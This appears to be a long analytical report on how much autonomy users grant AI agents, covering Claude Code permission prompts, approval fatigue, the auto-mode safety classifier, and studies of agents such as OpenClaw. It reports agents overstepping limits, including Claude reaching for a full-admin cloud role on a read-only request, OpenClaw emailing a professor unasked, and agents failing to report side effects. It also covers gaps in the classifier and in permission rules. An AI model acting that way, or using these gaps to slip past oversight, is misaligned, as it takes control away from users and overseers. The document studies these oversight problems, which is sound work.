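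A user might add a rule allowing Python after the tenth prompt to run the same test script. The rule, written `python:*`, allows much more than that script, because it matches any command that starts with the word "python". The agent can write a new program and run it under the same rule, and that program can delete a folder, read saved passwords, upload files or start other shell commands. A separate rule forbidding the shell's own delete command wouldn't help, because Python can delete files without it. Auto mode sets aside rules like `python:*` while it is on, because they would let commands skip its classifier.

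Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. This figure doesn't show how many of those sessions ran in the isolated containers and virtual machines for which Anthropic recommends that mode. A mistake there can do far less damage than one on a laptop that holds personal files.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This includes anyone who had ever done either, even someone who clicked once for a harmless command that lists files. The 25% counts sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. Neither figure can extend the February curve, which measured something else. Anthropic published all of these numbers while arguing that an automated check should replace the prompts, and evidence that users choose careless settings supports that argument.

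### Skill and the division of work

Being used to an agent is different from understanding the task. In the expertise study, Anthropic had Claude rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a reconciliation script must follow and notice when it gets a case wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

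The study divided the decisions in each session into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took around 10 actions per prompt, but about 8 when the user kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude took over the planning.

Experts got more work out of each prompt. A typical novice prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, while a typical expert prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of that gap seems to come from other differences between the sessions. After adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up its five-point expertise scale. That compounds to about 41% more actions for experts than for novices, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

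Some of the connection between expertise and how much the agent does on its own also comes from the way expertise was rated. Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions, and precise directions let an agent do more before it has to return to the user.

The experts' longer chains of actions don't look like carelessness. Sessions by people rated intermediate or higher reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. People who know what the result should look like can check the agent's work better, so they can let it do more between checks. However, the success figures come from the same transcripts as the expertise ratings, and they don't measure whether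 the code worked once people used it.

### Whether models can handle more autonomy than users grant

Anthropic concludes from the February study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. One argument for it is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. Anthropic reasons that if capability alone set the limit, their length should have jumped with each release.

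Jellyfish Research did see something like a jump. The longest turns it measured with Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at roughly 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. The first people to switch to a new model may be those who already run the longest jobs, so this isn't clear evidence that model capability limits turn length. Smooth growth is also inconclusive, because a new model's effect would be spread out if users moved to it gradually.

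Another argument that users could safely grant more autonomy relies on data from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The same changes could occur if staff were already granting exactly as much autonomy as the agent's improving performance justified, so they don't show that staff could safely have granted more.

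Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. It warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but still takes them together as a sign that users give the agent less autonomy than it can handle. The five hours are human working time, and the 42 minutes are the agent's running time. An agent that does five hours of human work in half an hour produces a half-hour turn even if no user has limited it. Many of the 45-second turns presumably ended because the job was done.

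Capability also doesn't settle how much autonomy is appropriate. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from what an agent is capable of. A user can reasonably give a very capable agent little autonomy where a mistake would do serious damage. To show an overhang, researchers would have to randomly vary how much autonomy agents have among similar users, then compare both the work finished and the damage done.

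Outcome data from real projects are mixed. Baumann and colleagues compared code changes in which the agent wrote over 99% of the lines with changes written entirely by people. An automated scanner found 0.47 newly introduced security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the agent's changes and 0.12 in the human-written ones. Users kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, compared with 56% in sessions where they shared the writing. The higher rate could mean that the agent's work was better or that people reviewed it less closely, and the projects may also have differed. But the results give little support to the idea that users give the agent less autonomy than it can handle.

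Anthropic also uses its findings to advise policymakers against requiring human approval for every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, because its product sells better with fewer interruptions. The advice may still be right, since people who approve actions without checking them won't catch the harmful ones, but the study didn't compare the harm done under different kinds of oversight.

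Developers' answers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggest another reason for the gap between what agents can do and what people allow. In 66% of the answers about granting more autonomy, developers asked for more reliable work. But in 59%, they asked to be able to limit, observe or undo the agent's actions, which a higher score on a capability test does not let them do.

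## A test of whether people read permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, but that rate can't show whether they read them. An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 tested this by showing 1,053 people one planted permission prompt each, for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it.

### What the testers saw

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

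The classifier, the model that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Its block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer, while the testers went from stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. Any serious doubt about the result would concern who the testers were and what they had at stake.

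### How much the person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also reported how often the classifier and the testers disagreed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, so both stopped 143 − 6 = 137. That leaves 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110 that neither stopped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
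|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0% of the commands. Combining it with the testers, who answered every prompt in 1,053 sessions, would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

The testers did worst on the commands the classifier missed, where a second check would have been most useful. They refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 6 of the 116 (5%) it allowed. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, and a gap that size is unlikely to be chance. Some of the commands probably looked less alarming, which made both the testers and the classifier more likely to miss them.

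The 0.6-point gain reflects inattentive review. Someone who caught 90% of the classifier's misses would have raised the total to about 99%. The testers also had to work through all the routine prompts before and after the dangerous one. People who saw only the few actions a classifier was unsure about might read them more carefully, but the experiment didn't test this.

Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked during the experiment. A catch rate means little without these figures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate test of the classifier on 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, in which it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

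The nearest figure for people is the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse in real use, where most prompts presumably concern harmless commands. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often, their 13.6% refusal rate is well above what random refusals would produce, so some of them were reading. Their 5% rate after 50 prompts is barely above 3%. By then, they may have been hardly better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones than people who never looked at the text. However, Claude Code users and the testers may have different habits.

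### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something that keeps repeating without consequences. The first permission prompt of the day interrupts the user, who reads it. By the fortieth, the user has seen thirty-nine harmless prompts that looked the same, appeared in the same place and needed the same key. Earlier research on computer security warnings found the same effect. In brain-imaging work, people's visual response to a warning dropped sharply once they had seen it before.

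Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue". When it first described auto mode, it reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. The later figure is 97%, so refusals fell from 7% to 3%. This could be because fatigue grew, because better models propose fewer bad commands, or because the mix of users changed.

Some loss of attention is reasonable, because fifty harmless prompts are evidence that the next one will be harmless too, and checking an action is less useful when the action is less likely to be wrong. But a user who had only learned that routine commands are safe would still stop at one that was not routine. Most testers approved a command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous, so it seems more likely that they had stopped reading than that they had read the command and judged the risk to be small.

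The fall from 17% to 5% may still overstate how much any one person's attention faded. Each tester faced only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare people who saw it early with different people who saw it after 50 others. Someone who clicks quickly gets through more prompts in a session, and may have been just as careless at the first one. Anthropic does not give the size of either group or explain how it chose when to make the swap. A second dangerous prompt in each session would have shown how much each person's attention changed.

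### Why people reject more plans than commands

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinize plans more closely than single commands.

Rejecting a plan is different from refusing a command, though. In plan mode, Claude explores the project and writes a proposal, normally without editing anything until the user approves. According to Anthropic, the user can then approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit by hand, or choose "No, keep planning" and tell Claude what to change. A user who picks the last option may only want a different layout for the report. The 39% therefore includes plans rejected over taste as well as over mistakes and dangers, and nobody has published the share of dangerous plans that users catch.

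Plans do have advantages for review. Users see only one per job, so they have less chance to get used to them, and they see it before the work starts, when a correction takes little effort. Plans are also in ordinary language and concern what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone. This fits the records of Baumann and colleagues, in which users often interrupted the agent just as it presented a plan.

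A prompt to approve a single command interrupts the work until the user answers, and judging the command may take technical knowledge. In one incident that Anthropic reports from its own offices, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a cloud role that grants full administrative control of the account. The classifier caught the mismatch. A person who didn't know what the role allowed could have read the whole command and still approved it.

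That case also shows why approving a plan can't replace checking commands. "Give the account read-only access to billing" would have been a good plan, but the way Claude carried it out was dangerous. Approving a plan can even reduce later checking, because the first option on the list normally switches the session to auto mode.

### How well the result carries over to real work

The testers had less reason to read the prompts than a developer whose own database could be damaged. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved in a test environment could do real harm. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Nobody can say which effect was stronger without measuring them, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a bookkeeper would stop a bad payment.

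The testers' skill is also uncertain. The announcement calls them "professional testers", but its chart caption calls them developers, as quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger. A person who rarely uses a command line may read a dangerous command carefully and still not recognize the danger. The decline over the session suggests that attention was part of the problem, since people don't forget what a command does within an hour or two. But about five in six testers approved the command even early on, when they had seen few prompts, and some of them may have done so because they didn't know what it did.

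The choice of commands may have favoured the classifier. Anthropic does not say who wrote them. If whoever wrote them worked from the list of dangers in the classifier's instructions, the classifier had an advantage it would lack against an unfamiliar kind of mistake.

The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorized, and it let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

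Anthropic concedes there that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it compared the classifier with typical testers rather than careful reviewers.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify a change that makes a product it sells more useful. Vorwerck (2026), writing for the company in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. According to the August announcement, among business customers who had adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25% more code changes, though early adopters may already have been more productive.

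Even so, modest biases could not account for the whole gap. If people with their own projects at stake stopped three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop about 41% of them, less than half of the classifier's share. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but he notes that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. He proposes finding ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, mainly as a defence against hostile instructions. Such a limit would still work if a person or a model misread a command.

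### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, 0 is a reversible change to a scratch file, 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company.

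Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which alone could produce the gap. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 63 end in serious unintended harm. If the monitoring flags 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, perhaps because it also flags dangerous attempts that the classifier blocked, the rate is 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes. Anthropic does not explain what causes a flag, so readers can't tell whether something like this happened.

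Users were also not randomly assigned to the two modes. Auto mode was optional at the time, so its users or their employers had chosen it. Some users also left it for their most dangerous work. Vorwerck describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many users do the same, the sessions with manual approval will contain more of the work that could cause severe harm.

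Manual sessions can also include commands that ran without a prompt under a broad standing rule, so people may never have reviewed some of the harmful ones. The grades also came from a model, which can make the same kind of mistake as the classifier about what a user "explicitly" requested. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the experiment with planted commands is much better evidence because both a person and the classifier reviewed each command.

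### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic first offered auto mode in March 2026, as a research preview for customers on the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). It stayed optional at first for large organizations and for customers who use Claude through cloud platforms, to give their administrators time to evaluate it (Help Net Security, *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions*, 2026).

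According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, with some exceptions, such as organizations that have applied the configuration for American health privacy law. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who don't write code also use these apps. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists automatic approval as the default in one version of the browser side panel.

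Users can still choose manual approval. Anyone who had already set another default kept it, though some were asked once whether to switch. In Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command now usually includes the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a user who is tired of prompts can stop most of them by choosing it.

In auto mode, reading files and editing them inside the project mostly skip the classifier, since the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. The classifier reviews most other actions, and the version Anthropic first described does this in two stages. A fast filter, which leans towards blocking, either allows an action or flags it. If it flags the action, the model reasons through the case before deciding. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

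The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also doesn't receive the results of those actions, so if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, permission prompts return, so the user decides the cases where the classifier has repeatedly found a problem. According to Anthropic, approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. Whether people read these prompts more carefully than the testers read theirs is still unknown, and is a more useful question for the current product.

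Anthropic writes that auto mode, the new default, also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so Claude hands fewer decisions back to the user. In exchange, limits that the user states in conversation have more force. If the user writes "don't push" or "wait until I review", the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit. But the classifier rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so it can lose one when the software shortens a long conversation to save space, which does not happen with a rule in the settings.

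Anthropic still advises users to check Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. It gives similar advice for browser tasks that involve money, messages sent in the user's name or important files, and suggests that users consider returning to manual approval for them. Claude in Chrome isn't allowed to make purchases or financial transactions in any mode, so it would find the plumber's invoice but leave the payment to the user.

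This advice relies on the same human attention that failed in the experiment. It may work better when prompts are few and the user knows why they are there. Some customers already use prompts this way. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode in every session but does not let it approve messages to other people. Users can get a similar result with a standing rule that requires a prompt for one type of action, even in auto mode.

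Under such a rule for payments, the bookkeeper would see one prompt per invoice, each for an action that can cost her money. But if she had sixty invoices on the last day of the month, she would still go past the fiftieth prompt before she finished.

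## Twenty students and an agent that sent email without asking

People stop reading permission prompts that come too often, but they also object when an agent never asks. In July 2026, Pochampally and colleagues at Virginia Tech reported on twenty students who used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine and can run commands, browse the web, edit files and send messages. In one task, OpenClaw emailed a professor without showing the students the message first. All twenty named the missing confirmation as the risk in that task, though most thought the email was adequate.

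The students were all computer science undergraduates who had used ChatGPT. Twelve had some experience with tools that act on a user's behalf, but none had used OpenClaw. Each spent about 45 minutes on a study machine with invented documents and a test email account, so no real professor received any email.

### Five tasks and their ratings

The researchers chose five tasks that differed in how private the material was, how much a mistake would matter and whether the user could undo the result. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven scales. The table shows the researchers' labels for the tasks and three of the average ratings. The last column shows how much the students wanted the agent to ask before acting.

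| Task | Privacy | Stakes | Reversibility | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | Irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
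| Check which assignment file to submit | Moderate | High | Irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students rated the email task differently from the other four. Their average trust was still just above the middle of the scale, but their wish to be asked was close to the maximum. Trust was back at 3.95 on the next task, which the same agent did minutes later. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the students judged each task separately rather than holding one fixed level of trust in OpenClaw.

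Pochampally and colleagues checked whether such differences could be chance with a Friedman test, which ranks each student's five ratings and tests whether the same tasks tend to rank high or low. If the task made no difference to trust, rankings this consistent would turn up about 3 times in 1,000 (χ²(4) = 16.08, p = .003). The students were still far from full agreement. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was .20 for trust and .44 for the wish to be asked.

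When the researchers compared the tasks in pairs, they found that students wanted to be asked about the email more than about any other task. Students trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with the file search, the internship comparison or the submission check, but the researchers report no significant difference in trust between the email and the schedule. The tasks did not differ significantly in how much students felt a need for supervision, wanted to verify the result or felt they knew what the agent would do.

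The trust comparisons may be weaker than they look. Testing many pairs makes it more likely that one will differ by chance, so the Bonferroni correction multiplies each p value by the number of comparisons. Five tasks make ten pairs, but when trust in the email task is compared with trust in the submission check, correction raises the p value only from .005 to .014, which implies a multiplier of about three. A multiplier of ten would give .05, the usual threshold, and a multiplier of four, for the four pairs that include the email task, would give .02. The result for the wish to be asked holds up under any of these multipliers.

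### Regret about work done well

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", when a user regrets that the agent acted without authorization even though its work was good. One student wrote that sending the email unchecked might be risky but that OpenClaw "did a good job" with the information it had. Another acknowledged telling it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped before sending it, because they might have wanted to add or leave out some detail.

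That second objection makes sense because the email did not exist yet when the student gave the instruction. People can authorize an agent to email a professor without authorizing whatever text it writes, just as they can ask it to pay the plumber before seeing the bill without agreeing to any amount.

The students understood that OpenClaw had sent the email and mostly found nothing wrong with it, but they wanted the chance to decide. Neither a more accurate agent nor a better explanation would have given them that. Their regret therefore differs from anger at an error, such as a wrong deadline in an email, which more accuracy would prevent. It also differs from what aviation researchers call automation surprise, in which pilots could not make sense of something the cockpit automation did, even when it was correct. A better explanation helps with that kind of confusion.

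The researchers also count a milder case from the schedule task, in which eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved the schedule as a file. One complained that it "failed to mention" doing so. This seems closer to automation surprise, since telling the students about the file in one sentence would probably have resolved the problem.

The evidence for regret is thin. None of the seven scales measured it. The researchers inferred it from written answers to a question about the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, which invites a complaint even from someone who was content. The unanimous answer shows where the students saw the risk, but not how much they minded. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some students may have objected partly to the quality of the work, or the unwanted sending may have lowered their opinion of it. Pochampally and colleagues argue that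 real stakes would have produced a stronger reaction. That is plausible, but the wording of the question may have made the reaction look stronger than it was.

A separate study gives better evidence that correct work can still reduce trust. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to judge agents in written scenarios, as if they were the user. In one, the user tells an agent to get confirmation before adding any language review session to their calendar. The agent asks the first time. Two days later, it adds a session in a free slot without asking and immediately tells the user. Across the scenarios, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent followed the user's preference about asking and then went against it, even though its work was correct. When the agent went back to following the preference, trust recovered only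 to 3.43, from 4.43 at the start.

### Reversibility, visibility and stakes

Pochampally and colleagues think the email caused the strongest reaction because the students could not take it back and another person would see it. They argue that if stakes mattered most, the submission check should have scored worst, because handing in the wrong version could hurt a student's grade. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways, and claim only that high stakes alone are not enough to produce the reaction.

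The submission check poses a problem even for that modest claim. The researchers label the task irreversible, but OpenClaw only identified the right file and checked for missing materials, and the student would have submitted the assignment. The low score of 2.40 is poor evidence about stakes, because asking whether an agent should check before acting means little when the agent only gives an answer. If OpenClaw had submitted the assignment itself, the students might have wanted it to ask first just as much as they did for the email.

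If the label is right and both tasks are irreversible, then irreversibility can't explain why they scored so differently. If the submission check was reversible, because the student could ignore the answer, then the two tasks differ in reversibility, in visibility to others and in whether the agent acted at all, and the study can't separate their effects.

All twenty students also did the tasks in the same order, with the email second and the submission check last. By the end they had more experience with the agent, which may have made them less keen to be asked. Twenty computer science students from one university can't show how a retired teacher or an office manager would react.

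The calendar scenario suggests that people can mind an unapproved action even when they can undo it and nobody else sees it. But that user had twice told the agent to ask, while the Virginia Tech students had given no such instruction, as far as the paper reports. Breaking an explicit limit may be enough to reduce trust, while irreversibility and visibility to others may matter more when the user has set no limit.

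*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tests reversibility more cleanly, using shopping decisions. It started with a favourable purchase, with a suitable product, good evidence, a normal price and the option to return it for a small shipping fee, and then changed one factor at a time. Fifteen people, including two who wrote the paper, chose the most they would let an agent do without asking. When the item was a final sale, nearly everyone chose "confirm first". They agreed much less about prices within the shopper's stated limit. So reversibility affects what people permit when the product and the price stay the same.

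It isn't the whole explanation, though, because even for the favourable purchase, 37 of 63 answers withheld permission to buy automatically. Shimizu and colleagues also did not vary whether other people would see the purchase, so their results can't show how visibility affects whether people give permission.

### An experiment that could separate them

Pochampally and colleagues propose a factorial experiment that would test every combination of reversibility and visibility while holding stakes constant. That would separate the effects of the two, but it couldn't show whether either matters more than stakes unless stakes varied too.

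The agent should take the same action in every version, such as booking a time slot for a student's coursework without asking. The versions would differ in whether the student can cancel the booking, whether the professor is notified of it, and whether the coursework counts for 1% or 20% of the grade. That makes eight versions, which each student would see in a different order. The booking would always be correct, so errors couldn't explain the reactions. A second group would use an agent that shows the booking and asks first, to measure how much of the reaction comes from the agent not asking.

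After each booking, students would rate how much they trust the agent, how much they want to be asked first, and how much they regret that it went ahead. They should also say how final, visible and important the booking seemed to them, because the researchers chose those labels themselves in the original study.

The figures below are invented to show how to read the results. Each is an average rating of how much participants wanted to be asked, across both levels of stakes.

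| | Student can cancel | Booking is final |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else sees it | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Professor gets a notice | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Here, finality adds 0.5 points when nobody sees the booking and 1.4 when the professor does. The difference of 0.9 is the interaction, the extra effect of combining finality with the professor seeing the booking. A large interaction would support the idea that the combination makes people want to be asked. If finality added about the same amount in both rows, the two factors would work separately.

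Twenty students would be too few for this. The study would need roughly 80 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.4 points, assuming that ratings vary about as much as they did at Virginia Tech and that one student's ratings of different versions correlate at about 0.5.

Whether reversibility matters more than stakes also depends on how large the stakes are. A booking that can't be undone may worry people more than having an extra 5% of the grade at risk, but less than an extra 50%. Testing several levels of stakes would be more useful than ranking the two in general, because the researchers could estimate how much of the grade has to be at risk before it matters as much as irreversibility.

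### Previews before irreversible steps

When asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 students chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. Pochampally and colleagues propose showing outgoing messages in a draft pane and changed files next to their old versions before the agent takes any step that is irreversible or visible to others.

Previews work well for email, because the student knows what they want to tell the professor and can judge the text in half a minute. But previews slow the agent down, and in a long job it may not be able to show a later step until it has done the earlier ones.

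Checking an agent's work during a job can save time overall. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. When the software placed checks at points chosen to save time, they finished 13.54% sooner than with a single check at the end, and 81% of them preferred the earlier checks. However, they benefited from catching mistakes early, which is different from keeping control over an email that is already good.

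Someone also has to decide which steps need a preview. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which a language model makes this decision. The model requires approval for actions that are irreversible or potentially harmful or impactful, and it has instructions to require approval when unsure. Unnecessary requests add to habituation and can also reduce trust, as they did in Oh and colleagues' scenarios when an agent kept seeking approval after the user had told it not to.

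An email preview would probably have resolved the students' complaint, because they would have decided whether to send the email. But a user can feel in control and still approve a bad email, so researchers would need to measure both regret and harm. Pochampally and colleagues sketched an interface with previews but did not test it.

### Rules by type of action

The researchers' second proposal is standing rules, much like those coding agents already have. For example, the agent would ask once about writing files and then remember the answer. The ratings support different rules for different actions, because the same students who wanted to be asked about the email cared much less about being asked during the file search.

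*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working example for scientific computing, in which the rules depend on both what the agent does and where it does it. The agent can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without approval. It has to ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because changes there could alter its own permissions. By default, it also asks before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

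Ordinary users may find it harder to write such rules for themselves. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions a model had flagged. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

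The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for the people who decided every action and 54% for the group with the model. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the group with rules and the people who decided every action was statistically reliable.

The rules explain part of this. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent tried to act, and then they mostly said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, people approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

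People with rules also approved a larger share of the unrequested actions they saw, 67% compared with 40% among those who decided everything. Some of that gap arises because the most cautious people with rules had chosen "never" and so saw no prompt. But even with them included, 60% of the group's unrequested actions went through. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The study can't confirm this, and Yan recruited some of the group later, without random assignment.

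An "ask before sending" rule would still have given the Virginia Tech students the confirmation step they found missing, though it wouldn't have guaranteed that they used it well. A "never" rule gives firmer protection, and in Yan's study it stopped every action it covered, but it also blocks emails the user wants to send.

Software also has to recognize the type of action before it can apply a rule. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools into categories by their descriptions. In a simulation with "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools in the blocked category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. If a user forbids deleting, the agent might still be able to delete things with a tool whose description doesn't make clear that it deletes.

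Remembering a user's answer is the riskiest part of the proposal. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and so shouldn't count as a stable preference. It also recommends distinguishing refusal of one action from refusal of a whole approach. For example, a student who rejects a draft email to a professor may only want a politer opening, so the agent shouldn't conclude that it must never email professors.

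Preferences from one kind of task may not carry over to another, either. Shimizu and colleagues could predict a person's limits on automatic purchases fairly well from 30 to 40 of that person's decisions. But a model trained on one annotator's decisions about clothes was right only about a third of the time when applied to hotels, or the reverse, compared with more than 80% of the time within either domain.

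### A log of side effects

For actions that don't justify an interruption, Pochampally and colleagues suggest a running log of the files the agent reads, creates or changes. The log would have shown the students the extra schedule file. It would also have shown them all that OpenClaw had opened financial documents unrelated to the question during the file search, which only some of them noted. The researchers concede that people may ignore a log that is too detailed.

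The software around the agent should write this log, because agents don't reliably report what they have done. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that might fit more than one record. In one test where the user could undo the action, 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead told the user in at most half of their runs. In another test, which involved an irreversible cancellation, one model mentioned the other matching record in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation.

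A log works best for actions the user can reverse, which sending an email is not. There is some evidence that people will reverse an agent's actions when they can. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), 11 of 37 participants used a rollback function a total of 17 times, 13 of them outside the two tasks that called for it. *Task-State Governance* also points out that a cancellation message doesn't truly undo the first message, since the other person has already read it.

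An undo command is also not enough to justify letting an agent act freely, according to *Can You Undo It?* (2026). The software needs a copy of the earlier state, permission to restore it and a tested way of doing so, and restoring it must not erase later work. If the agent overwrites the bookkeeper's payment list on Monday and she reads the log on Thursday, restoring Monday's copy could delete three days of her entries.

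## What people say they would delegate, and what users report

The Virginia Tech students judged five tasks, most of them part of university life. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in November, covered much more of daily life, from finding recipes to coping with stress. It asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if the AI could do all of it. Nobody used an agent for the survey, so the answers are about imagined delegation. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked at real use in September, analysing 73,093 Reddit posts and comments. The people who wrote them describe their own experience with OpenClaw, the agent the students had tried.

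### Which tasks people would hand over

Wheeler and colleagues wrote 45 short task descriptions, five for each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from every area on a scale from 0 ("none" of the task) to 4 ("the entire amount"), for a total of 2,601 ratings.

| Area | One of its five tasks | Average share people would hand over (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Book flights and hotels | 2.40 |
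| Communication | Draft messages and emails | 2.37 |
| Learning | Make flashcards and quizzes | 2.26 |
| Household | Adjust heating and lighting | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancel unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Prepare expense claims | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keep track of medication | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Write and revise stories | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Write a journal | 1.51 |

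Across all areas, people chose "the entire amount" in 15.0% of ratings and "none" in 16.0%. They would have handed over the whole task in 25.3% of communication ratings but only 10.0% of mental health ratings, where they chose "none" in 31.8%. Finance ratings were split in a way the average doesn't show, with the third-highest share of any area for "the entire amount" (17.0%) and the second-highest for "none" (18.7%).

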